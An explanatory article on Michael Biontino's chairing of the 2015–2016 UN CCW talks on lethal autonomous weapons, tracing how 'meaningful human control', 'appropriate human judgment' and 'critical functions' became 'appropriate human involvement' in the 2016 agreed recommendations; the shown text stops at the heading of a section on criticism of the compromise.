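# Michael Biontino and the dispute over "meaningful human control" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2015–2016

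## What talks did Biontino chair, and what could a chair's report do?

Michael Biontino chaired two United Nations meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), from 13 to 17 April 2015 and from 11 to 15 April 2016. He was then Germany's Permanent Representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiate arms control treaties. States did not agree on a definition of LAWS at either meeting. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) roughly defines them as weapons that could identify and attack a target without human supervision.

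Most of the states that spoke wanted people to keep some role in the use of autonomous weapons, but they could not agree on what to call it. Some took up "meaningful human control", a phrase the British NGO Article 36 had coined. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) talked about a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. As chair, Biontino had to put this disagreement into writing. How much his wording counted depended on the kind of text he was writing.

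### The treaty and its consensus rule

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. UNODA's *CCW Meeting Takes Forward Mandate on Laws* (2015) lists their subjects as non-detectable fragments, landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States that want a rule on a new weapon can negotiate another protocol.

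Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before such lasers were operational. Nearly everyone in the LAWS talks accepted that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet either.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. The legal question in the talks was whether people could meet these duties while using a weapon that picks its own targets, or whether states needed a new rule.

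CCW members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs seeking a ban, wrote a detailed account of each of the early meetings. She noted in *Report on Activities* (2014) that any single state could have prevented the talks from starting. The rule still applies. In November 2024, the CCW's annual meeting had to go ahead in informal mode because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

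States that lose patience with the consensus rule can leave and negotiate elsewhere. Wareham (2016) recalled in *Report on Activities* that they had done so twice. After the CCW adopted a weak landmine protocol in 1996, Canada launched the process that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway launched the process that produced the 2008 convention banning them. A chair of the LAWS talks could therefore fail by losing either the states that wanted no new law, any one of which could block him, or the states that wanted a ban, which could negotiate one elsewhere.

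### The 2014 meeting

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, not Biontino, chaired the first meeting, held over four days in May 2014. The attendance figures below come from *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, and Wareham's counts match them almost exactly.

| Meeting | Chair | States | Invited experts | Texts that came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Simon-Michel (France) | 87 | 18 | Chair's report |
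| 13–17 April 2015 | Biontino (Germany) | 90 | 30 | Chair's report |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Biontino (Germany) | 94 | 34 | Chair's report; agreed recommendations |

Biontino took part in the 2014 talks as a "friend of the chair", one of the ambassadors whom a chair asks to run individual sessions, and ran the technical session. In his summary he reported a widespread understanding that "some sort of human control should always be maintained", but added that nobody had clearly defined what this control should look like. He would have to write about the same problem when he first chaired the talks a year later.

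Simon-Michel circulated his draft report on the last afternoon. It contained two sentences on meaningful human control, the phrase that mattered most to campaigners, and Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* reproduces them. According to the draft, many speakers had stressed that meaningful human control "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", while other delegations had said that the concept "requires further study in the context of the CCW".

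In this cautious passage, Simon-Michel did not define or recommend the term, or say how many delegations stood on each side. Wareham saw an "emerging consensus" around the concept in his report, but the two sentences do not support that reading. According to her own notes of the closing session, India and the United States hesitated to endorse the concept. Delegates followed the CCW's usual practice and did not debate the draft, since it was the chair's responsibility and no state had to endorse it. The only changes Simon-Michel announced were the addition of a missing word to the title and four countries to the list of participants. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cites the final version of June 2014 under his name alone.

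The baseline for judging Biontino is the written record as it stood when he took over, according to which many speakers found "meaningful human control" potentially useful and others wanted to study it further.

### Two mandates, two kinds of text

Every CCW meeting has a mandate, a short decision by the member states that sets its subject and what it must produce. The 2015 mandate, as given by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provided for up to five days of informal discussion on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair was to submit a report to the states' annual meeting in November "under his or her own responsibility, ... objectively reflecting the discussions held". Simon-Michel's mandate had used almost the same wording.

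The phrase about responsibility meant that the chair needed no one's approval for what he wrote, and that his words committed no state to anything. The phrase about objectivity required him to describe the debate without settling it. In practice, a delegation that disliked a passage could complain about it but could not veto it. On the last afternoon in 2015, Biontino presented a 28-page draft and heard comments from India, Cuba, the United States and others. The meeting then closed without adopting the report, which, as Wareham explained in *Report on Activities* (2015), was never meant to be a formal outcome.

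Many governments wanted more than this from the next round. Most of those that spoke about the way ahead in April 2015 asked for a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, while France, India and the United Kingdom preferred to carry on as before. The argument resumed at the annual meeting that November. Austria, China, Ireland, Mexico and others called for formal talks. Russia thought it "premature to step up the mandate" when the technology had no working models, as Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* records. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.)

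The states agreed to hold a third informal week, again with Biontino in the chair, and added one new sentence to the mandate. It said that the experts' meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", which would go to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. Campaigners complained that the mandate lacked ambition, while Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who had presided over the negotiation, called it an important step forward. The campaigners had a point, since the format had hardly changed. But Aryasinha was also right, because the new sentence allowed the meeting, for the first time, to produce a text agreed by the states themselves.

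The 2016 mandate also kept the chair's own report, which Biontino was to submit "in his personal capacity". The two earlier mandates had included a clause about objectively reflecting the discussions, but it is absent from the 2016 text that UNODA reproduces. It is hard to know whether anyone meant anything by the omission.

On the final day of the 2016 meeting, Biontino presented a 16-page draft of his report. Four states commented on it, and nobody adopted it. The recommendations ran to only a few paragraphs but took far more work. According to Wareham, Biontino held three rounds of informal consultations, lasting more than four hours in all, and went through three drafts before states accepted a fourth. India accepted a reference to weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on new weapons, only after the others added "in the context of LAWS". China was not satisfied with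 the text but did not block it. Russia accepted it but called the recommendations "informal" and insisted that they would not prejudge the Review Conference.

A phrase in the recommendations is therefore evidence of what every state in the room could tolerate. The same phrase in the chair's report would show only that Biontino had heard it, or thought it summed up what he had heard. But the report can record both sides of a quarrel at length because it needs nobody's consent, while a text that every state must approve tends to use words that nobody minds very much.

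The recommendations agreed in April were not binding. The Review Conference still had to act on them, and Russia reminded a preparatory meeting in September that the GGE was so far only a recommendation. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, wrote that "Biontino's report" recommended the new group, although the proposal's authority came from the states that had agreed it by consensus. In December the Review Conference set up the GGE. The group's mandate has tied its work to "the agreed recommendations" of 2016, but not to Biontino's account of the debates, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) still includes that phrase about the recommendations.

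### What the chair controlled

Biontino had no power to overrule a delegation. He did decide a good deal before any delegation spoke.

Some weeks before the 2015 meeting, he circulated an annotated programme and a "food-for-thought" paper setting out the issues he wanted states to discuss. He also suggested that governments submit papers, and five did: Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan. Meier, speaking for the American delegation, singled out Biontino's paper for thanks in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015). Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* lists it under "Germany", next to the national papers, so it could be mistaken for a German position paper. Biontino had written it to prepare the meeting, and Germany had its own seat there to state its views.

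He told UN Geneva that his aims for that meeting were to give room "in a balanced way" to every relevant issue and to move, where appropriate, towards "a more policy-oriented discussion". The second aim required judgement, because a chair who steers a meeting towards subjects on which he expects common ground has to decide where that ground lies.

He could also steer the talks through the agenda. Before both meetings the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked him to make meaningful human control a theme of every session. The 2016 programme, published by UNODA (2016), names it in only one, on the Tuesday afternoon, under the heading "Towards a working definition of LAWS". "Human judgment" appears directly below it, and "critical functions" was on the programme that morning. The agenda presented these rival phrases as concepts for delegates to refine on the way to a definition, whereas the campaigners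 wanted meaningful human control to be a requirement that weapons must meet. Even so, delegates brought up meaningful human control throughout the week.

He also chose the experts whose presentations opened the thematic sessions. The 2014 speakers had all been men. The Campaign gave Biontino a binder listing women he might invite, and ten of the 30 speakers in 2015 were women. He invited Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that had coined "meaningful human control", to speak on the Tuesday afternoon of the 2016 talks, so Moyes could explain the term to governments from the podium. The next day's panel on IHL included an officer from the United States Naval War College and a lawyer from the ICRC.

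Eight friends of the chair ran the thematic sessions at each of Biontino's meetings. In 2016 they came from Chile, Colombia, Finland, France, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. None represented the United States, Russia, China or Israel, and none came from a country that had called for a ban before the week began. Chile joined the ban's supporters on the Thursday, in a session that its ambassador was chairing. The friends summed up their sessions on the last day. Biontino opened each day by summarising the one before, and he built his report from those summaries, so delegations heard much of it in instalments and had several chances to object before they saw a full draft.

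Biontino's last advantage was that he wrote the first draft. A footnote in the 2016 programme tasked the chair with presenting possible recommendations, and Biontino promised delegations a text at the beginning of the week. Everyone else then had to argue for changes to his wording. The campaigners understood that the wording mattered, and in the first round of consultations Wareham asked states to retain clear language on human control.

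## What did states, the ICRC and Article 36 mean by their competing terms?

The campaigners cared about the wording because the rival terms implied different roles for people. Article 36 wanted someone to judge every attack. The United States also counted earlier judgment by the engineers who design and test a weapon and the commander who decides to use it. The ICRC's term, "critical functions", referred to a weapon's selecting and attacking targets, and left open how much a person must do during those functions.

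Wareham is the main source for what states said at the talks. She worked from posted statements and notes that campaigners took, so some of the words she attributes to diplomats may be a note-taker's.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 commentary on British policy, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In March 2013 a British defence minister had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36 replied in a briefing for the 2014 meeting that the important thing was to explain what this control consisted of.

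Heather Roff, an academic who worked with the organisation, and Richard Moyes later set out the reasoning in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Together, the premises call for more than token control, and "meaningful" expresses that requirement without specifying how much control is enough.

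Moyes conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could serve the same purpose. In a background paper that Article 36 published for the April 2016 meeting, he explained that he preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas what is appropriate depends on the context. He also liked that it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative or technical check.

The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and most of the legal argument is about "individual attacks". IHL puts its duties on people, who must apply them to each attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify the target, choose the means, and cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. Moyes inferred that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person makes a fresh legal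 judgment and can act on it in time.

Moyes accepted that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, provided it has some boundary in space and time, but he worried that autonomous weapons would stretch that boundary. If a commander could treat a month of fighting across a whole province as one attack, he could approve it on its expected overall results, even though it contained many strikes that would be unlawful on their own. Moyes argued that national weapons reviews would not solve this, because the new weapons would loosen the tests that reviewers apply. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also called for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Moyes wanted states to affirm a requirement that he saw as implicit in the structure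 of existing law, though he did not think that the law straightforwardly imposed a narrow limit on autonomous weapons.

He broke control down into four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users understand how it works and what it will do;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the weapon (including what kinds of object it will take for a target) and the place where it will operate;
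- timely human judgment and action, with a chance to intervene if the weapon operates for long;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the people who produce and maintain the system and supply its information.

The second element implies, as a rule of thumb, that when a weapon operates over a larger area or for a longer time in equally complex surroundings, its user knows less about what it will encounter and so has less control over it. The surroundings matter too, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area on land. Moyes left states to decide how much of each element is enough.

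The term "meaningful human control" was popular. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' count, which Wareham gives, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate of April 2015 expressed interest in it. The count is loose. Wareham's footnote names 19 states, including Greece, which is not among the 32 speakers, and Switzerland, which criticised the term the next day. Austria had submitted a working paper that Reaching Critical Will lists as *The concept of "meaningful human control"*.

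Those who used the phrase "meaningful human control" did not necessarily mean the same thing by it. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, over the weapon's critical functions or over the weapon system as a whole. A government that meant control over the system as a whole could probably accept a weapon that ran unattended for days.

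France called the concept "too vague" and thought predictability might be a more promising subject. India, already sceptical in 2014, said its doubts "have deepened" because the term's meaning, purpose and implications were unclear. Switzerland considered it "an ethical not legal issue". The Swiss delegation said that adjectives such as meaningful, effective, adequate and appropriate had "no meaning by themselves" and that states should discuss control in relation to a clearly identified goal. China acknowledged that the concept had support but warned against assuming that states which had said nothing were also in favour. A year earlier, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) had listed France and Switzerland among the states that stressed the importance of meaningful human control. Either both governments had since become less supportive or the campaign had interpreted their statements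 as more supportive than they were.

Article 36 had a good answer to the charge of vagueness. Any alternative to "meaningful" is just as vague until states define the control it describes, so a state that finds the term vague has a reason to ask for talks on defining it. UNIDIR pointed out that IHL already relies on terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering". Article 36 also wanted governments to explain how they ensured control over their existing weapons, which would have helped define the term. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) was less convincing when it suggested that whether delegates found the concept useful probably depended on whether they wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons. Pakistan wanted a ban on such weapons and still declared itself "equally confused" by the term.

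Specifying what "meaningful human control" requires is also difficult, because a strict definition could condemn weapons that almost everyone accepts, while a loose one might allow the weapons that campaigners feared. *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described how people control present-day weapons. Operators make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to know that an action is lawful, and use realistically tested weapons that they have been trained to handle. CNAS took no position on whether states should adopt the term. In 2014, according to UNIDIR, its researcher Paul Scharre had objected that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards.

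Governments that opposed a ban had another reason to be careful about the term. Wareham wrote that for the campaign, a requirement of meaningful human control "simply mirrors" a ban on fully autonomous weapons, with the requirement as a positive obligation and the ban as a negative one. In 2016 Moyes proposed defining LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control. Anyone who accepted both his definition and his requirement would already have agreed that LAWS were unacceptable. But states could adopt the term without supporting a ban. Wareham records that in 2016 the Netherlands said it did not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium either.

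### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American phrase is slightly older. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires the Pentagon's own weapons programmes to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Meier told the 2015 meeting that the directive set up an approval process and technical criteria for autonomous weapons, and that it "neither encourages nor prohibits" their development.

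The Pentagon kept this wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023 (CNAS 2023). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. That update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

In 2015 the American delegation objected that people could read "meaningful human control" too narrowly and so miss much of what goes into using a weapon well. It wanted human judgment at every stage of development, acquisition and use. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, added that the relationship between human and machine "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". This argument has some merit, because engineers decide what the software will treat as a target, testers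 decide whether it is reliable enough, and a commander decides whether to activate it in a particular place. A bad decision at any of these points can kill civilians even if an operator is watching the screen at the end.

Yet Moyes's four elements also cover the design of the technology, the information behind an attack and accountability across the whole system. He and the Americans differed over whether good judgment early on can make up for a lack of it later. Moyes thought claiming that a machine could be programmed with the legal judgment was "an abrogation of human legal agency". The American phrase refers to judgment over "the use of force" and does not require a separate judgment for each attack.

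Israel went further in the same direction. It told the 2015 meeting that people would apply their judgment throughout research, programming, testing, review and the decision to employ a weapon. LAWS "will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", it said, because they would operate as people had designed them to. Article 36 also insisted that machines do not make legal judgments, but concluded that a person must make one for each attack. If designing and programming a weapon is enough human judgment, it is hard to think of a weapon that would lack it, since people design and program them all.

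The United Kingdom referred to both human control and human judgment. It said that its weapons would always be under human control, and in 2015 it listed ten questions its targeting staff ask to validate a target, a process it called "fundamentally based upon human judgment". In 2016 it described an "intelligent partnership" in which autonomous systems assist people, and responsibility starts with the operator and extends up the chain of command.

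The ten questions at least partly answered Article 36's demand for an explanation, but they concern how staff choose a target, and some weapons select the final target after launch. Article 36 had cited Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that searches with radar for objects matching a signature in its memory and destroys itself if it finds none. Its users can confine the search to a designated area. Even so, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, and the missile was given additional mechanisms for human oversight.

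Critics of the American term said that it was vague too. Meier had called "meaningful human control" subjective, but "appropriate" is no more precise. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* complained in April 2016 that the United States had not made clear what level of judgment an individual attack needs, and Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the reissued directive was a missed chance to clear up such ambiguities. Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) tried to reconcile the two terms by arguing that human judgment implies at least some human control. That seems right, since a commander who judges an attack unlawful can do little about it without a way to stop the weapon.

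In a three-page statement the same day, the United States explained how people could exercise appropriate judgment in using autonomous weapons, "including potential LAWS". On the American view, a weapon could therefore count as a LAWS and still be subject to appropriate human judgment, which Moyes's definition rules out.

### Autonomy in critical functions

ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon system by its function, as one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The system does not have to be intelligent or able to learn to meet this definition.

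Some weapons in service already meet this definition, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, loitering munitions that search a wide area for targets, and torpedoes that wait underwater and attack on their own. The ICRC deliberately included them because it wanted states to study why they found certain existing weapons legally and ethically acceptable, and then to ask which new developments would raise concerns.

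The United States and the United Kingdom wanted to discuss only future weapons. Meier, speaking for the United States, cited the mandate's phrase "emerging technologies" and said that existing defensive systems "such as Patriot/AEGIS" were not LAWS. The UK also wanted to exclude highly automated weapons already in service. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that would understand what its commander intended and why, and would decide how to act without human oversight. The UK had said in 2015 that such weapons "may never exist".

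The Americans were right about the wording of the mandate. But the British definition required an autonomous weapon to understand its commander's reasons, so a weapon that could hunt for people across a whole city without that understanding would not qualify. The ICRC replied that many experts see no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that the main legal and ethical questions are the same for both. India refused to offer a definition and called the existing ones "self-serving", saying their proponents wanted to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons.

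The ICRC distinguished three stages at which people can exercise control: when they develop the weapon, when they deploy and activate it, and while it is selecting and attacking targets. It assumed that people would exercise control at the first two stages. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016) says it was unclear whether that control could make up for minimal or no control at the third. The United States and Article 36 disagreed over much the same question, and the ICRC did not take a side. It encouraged states to build their discussions around human control, "whether 'meaningful', 'appropriate' or 'effective'".

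States could therefore combine the ICRC's term with the others. Japan described LAWS as weapons that lack meaningful human control in their critical functions. New Zealand wanted people to keep control over those functions and did not mind which adjective described that control.

Switzerland had asked in 2015 what the control was for, and in 2016 it answered that the purpose was compliance with IHL. It proposed to define autonomous weapons as those that can carry out "tasks governed by IHL" wholly or partly in place of a person when using force. The definition covers attacks on property as well as on people, and Switzerland questioned whether the word "lethal" was needed in the name. Like the ICRC's definition, it is based on what the machine does, but the tasks that count are those where the law imposes duties. Switzerland thought it was too early to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable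 ones. New Zealand endorsed the Swiss approach, Canada saw value in it, and even Russia, which offered no definition of its own, recommended that states discuss it.

### A ship's gun in automatic mode

UNIDIR suggested studying existing systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, because their use had caused little concern. Suppose a warship expects a missile attack. The missiles may arrive too fast for the crew to approve each shot, so an officer switches the gun to automatic mode. She has already set the sector it will cover, the speed and course that mark an object as a threat, and a limit of twenty minutes. The gun then finds objects that fit these settings and fires at them.

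Article 36 would ask whether the operator knew, when she switched on the gun, which objects it might mistake for a missile and what else was flying in that sector. It would also ask whether she can stop the gun and whether someone will answer for a mistake. These questions apply even though the gun is defensive, because defensive fire also counts as an attack under IHL. Nobody approves each shot, but twenty minutes of fire against one wave of missiles could plausibly count as a single attack, which she has judged in advance.

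Under the American term, her decision counts towards the appropriate level of judgment, along with the engineers' choice of what the gun can recognise, the tests, the legal review and the crew's training. The United States would add that the talks were not about guns already in service. The UK made a similar point in 2015 about defensive systems with an automatic mode, saying that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters".

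The gun meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon as soon as it enters automatic mode, because it then selects and attacks targets by itself. The ICRC would then look for controls on its use: a single task, objects rather than people as its main targets, limits on area and time, and a way to switch it off. Switzerland's definition would probably cover the gun too, because it takes over part of the task of distinguishing a lawful target from an airliner.

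Everyone in the talks could probably have accepted this gun. But if the officer left it in automatic mode for three weeks, with a wider sector and looser settings, while the ship patrolled a busy strait, she could not know on the first day what would fly past on the twentieth. Article 36 would say she had lost meaningful control, because no single judgment of hers could cover all the attacks that might follow. The ICRC would doubt whether her control at activation was still enough, because the limits that made the gun predictable had been weakened.

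The American answer is harder to work out. According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for more human input. If the commander intended three weeks, and tests had shown that the gun could tell airliners from missiles, her judgment might still count as appropriate.

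## How did Biontino's papers, reports and recommendations treat the terms?

In 2015, Biontino had to describe the dispute over terms in a way that delegations would accept as fair. In 2016, he had to find words for the human role that none of them would block. His 2015 report referred to "human control", but the text that states agreed in 2016 referred to "appropriate human involvement".

### The terms on the 2015 programme

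Biontino's food-for-thought paper for 2015 was an official document of the meeting. UNODA's *Réunion d'Experts de 2015 sur les SALA*, the French page on the talks, lists it beside his annotated programme and puts the five national papers under a separate heading. Meier described the food-for-thought paper as covering the "challenges associated with" LAWS. In the programme, Biontino placed the rival terms under the "characteristics" of LAWS, which had two half-day sessions. According to Wareham, the first session covered both meaningful human control and autonomy in critical functions, as well as features that might help delegates understand these weapons.

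The heading suited "critical functions" better than "meaningful human control". The ability to select and attack targets by itself can sensibly be called a characteristic of a weapon. Whether someone has meaningful control also depends on where and for how long they use the weapon, and what they know about the area. Someone could have meaningful control of a ship's gun for twenty minutes but no longer have it after three weeks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an NGO in the campaign, pointed out during the session that meaningful human control was supposed to be a normative standard, not a technical one, and asked how states could achieve it.

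Poland treated the term as an aid to discussion. It asked about making the term a starting point for national strategies, and the next day called it a useful framework that would not prejudge the result of the talks. Article 36, however, told delegates that the concept offered guidance for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and that nobody should treat it as a framework for developing them.

### The 2015 report

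Rebecca Crootof, then a legal scholar at Yale, quotes three passages from Biontino's draft report in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW 2015 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons* lists a separate final version, so Biontino may have changed some of the wording after delegations commented on the draft.

Biontino wrote, without naming any states, that there "seems to be a widespread understanding" that a weapon system needs "some kind of human control" to be legally and ethically acceptable. He had written something similar in his 2014 summary of the technical session, but he now linked control to law and ethics. He had good grounds for the claim. By Wareham's account, two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening session had referred to a need for meaningful, effective or adequate human control. Even Russia said that the human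 factor in decisions to use certain weapons should increase as the weapons became more autonomous. But China had warned against counting silent states as supporters, so Biontino was sensible to write "seems".

He was less encouraging about the campaigners' term. He wrote that "several states" doubted its "added value" and found it "too vague, subjective and unclear". Again he gave no names, but the complaints match those of France, India and the United States. A reader who had not attended could not tell that the sceptics included three major military powers, any of which could block an agreement.

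The remaining passage, on the law, describes meaningful human control as potentially "useful as a policy approach" to shortcomings in current technology, but says it "should not be applied as a legal criterion" because it could make existing targeting law ambiguous. The passage, as Crootof quotes it, doesn't attribute this view to anyone, so it reads like a ruling by the chair. More likely, Biontino was summarising an argument from the legal session, where two of the three invited experts, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, had said that existing law was sufficient and rejected a ban.

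The objection is serious. If states added a separate test of meaningful control to those IHL already sets, military lawyers would have to decide what to do about an attack that passed the existing tests but failed the new one. Crootof shared part of this worry. She argued that in cyber defence, a rule that a person must approve every action in time would be "a dangerous impediment", and that states should not prioritise control in ways that weaken existing protections.

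Article 36 could reply that its term only spelled out what existing law implies. It would also have disputed the reference to "current technology", which implies that people could give up control once machines improve. Its objection to handing legal judgment to a machine would remain even if machines became more accurate.

Biontino reported wide acceptance of human control as an idea and specific objections to "meaningful human control" as a name for it, and he was firmer on both points than Simon-Michel had been in 2014. However, Crootof chose her quotations from his report for an article about the term's vagueness, so they may make the report seem less favourable to the term than it was.

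### The week of drafting in 2016

Before the 2016 meeting, Biontino circulated another food-for-thought paper, on the issues the meeting would cover, with a draft agenda. Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland also sent papers, and the ICRC submitted a working paper for the first time.

He moved the terms from "characteristics" to the two sessions on a working definition. The programme published by UNODA lists the three rival terms there, along with "autonomy", "predictability" and "indicator based approaches". France and the United States had both criticised "meaningful human control", and the agenda now also included the concepts they preferred. France had favoured predictability the year before, and human judgment was the American alternative, which Wareham does not mention in her description of the 2015 programme. Delegates were supposed to refine all six concepts and find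 first ways to "operationalize" them, or make them usable in practice.

Wareham reports that Biontino opened the meeting on Monday 11 April by saying that views were converging on some points. One was that states should not hand lethal force over to machines "without possibility of human intervention".

This was a real limit, though not the one Article 36 wanted. Crootof distinguishes three things a state might mean by meaningful human control: a person must approve each action, a person must supervise the weapon and be able to veto what it does, or a person need only have programmed it. Biontino's sentence comes closest to supervision with a veto. It would rule out a weapon that nobody could stop after launch, but it would allow one that chose its own targets while an operator watched. Israel's position in 2015, that people exercise their judgment by designing, programming and deciding to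 employ a weapon, did not clearly require even that much. Biontino presented the sentence as a shared perception, not as his own opinion, so it is only weak evidence of what he thought.

Delegates received copies of Biontino's draft recommendations on Tuesday morning, while NGOs were calling for stronger action. He told delegates that every element came from the previous year's discussions or from Monday's. The two sessions on definitions had not yet begun, so when Moyes and the American delegation explained their terms that afternoon, they could influence only later drafts.

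The consultations took place on Wednesday evening and over lunch on Thursday and Friday. They were off the record, and it is unclear who proposed the word "involvement". In the first round, Wareham asked states to "retain" clear language on human control, which suggests that the draft already contained it. If it did, the states replaced it within two days.

The replacement had a precedent in April 2015, when Israel mentioned "various phrases referring to the appropriate degree of human involvement" and included meaningful human control among them, according to Wareham's report on that meeting. Israel's wording was a neutral label for all the rival terms, and the 2016 compromise used almost the same words for much the same purpose. The similarity fits Biontino's remark that he had drawn on the previous year's discussions, but it does not show that Israel supplied the wording.

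With Biontino in the chair, the meeting adopted the fourth draft at about 5:50 on Friday evening. Under the agreed text, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". The group should identify the characteristics of LAWS, elaborate a working definition, and consider compliance with IHL, ethical questions, regional and global stability, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and the risks from cyber operations. On the human role, the states affirmed that views on two subjects were of "critical importance". One was "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force", and the other was the "issue" of delegating the use of such force.

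In his concluding remarks Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment.

### What the phrase kept and dropped

| | Article 36 | United States | Agreed text, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "meaningful" | "appropriate levels" | "appropriate" |
| Human role | "control" | "judgment" | "involvement" |
| Applies to | "over individual attacks" | "over the use of force" | "with regard to lethal force" |
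| Used as | a requirement for every attack | a requirement for the design of American weapons | a subject on which states have views |

The compromise took "appropriate" from the American phrase, and the only word it shared with Article 36's was "human", which was in both. Controlling a weapon requires being able to determine what it does, and exercising judgment requires at least thinking about whether to use it, but a person can be involved just by taking some part. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her is involved in the attack, although Article 36 had devised its term to exclude that case. Under the agreed phrase, a critic could object to her role only on the ground that it is not "appropriate", and the states did not say what kind of involvement would be.

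On Friday morning Jai Galliott, an Australian academic whom Biontino had invited, argued that people can keep meaningful human control even when they are not involved in the decision to use lethal force. He wanted a mechanism for holding designers and engineers accountable. If he was right, involvement is not simply a weaker form of control, because a weapon could be under meaningful control with nobody involved at the moment that most concerned the campaigners.

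The new wording also replaced "over" with "with regard to". A person has control or judgment "over" something, but involvement "with regard to" lethal force implies no authority. The new wording dropped "individual attacks" as well, and with it Article 36's demand for a fresh human judgment for each attack. "Lethal force" is also narrower than the American "use of force", and Switzerland had questioned the word "lethal" that same week.

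The phrase also omits the ICRC's term "critical functions", which would have directed attention to the time when a weapon is selecting and attacking targets. States that agree on "involvement" can locate it at that stage or in the weapon's design, years earlier, which suited the United States and Israel. The ICRC had asked whether control at the early stages can make up for its absence later, and that question remained unanswered.

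The words about delegation came from a moral argument that many governments had made about machines killing people, not from either source text. Greece, for instance, had said in 2015 that the "fundamental question" was whether people should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. On Monday Biontino had described a limit on such delegation as common ground. By Friday, delegation was an "issue", and the words about the possibility of human intervention did not accompany it.

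In this sentence, the states affirmed only that "views" on human involvement were critically important, not that the involvement itself was. A government could accept that while believing that no one needed to be involved once a weapon was active.

### Criticism of the compromise

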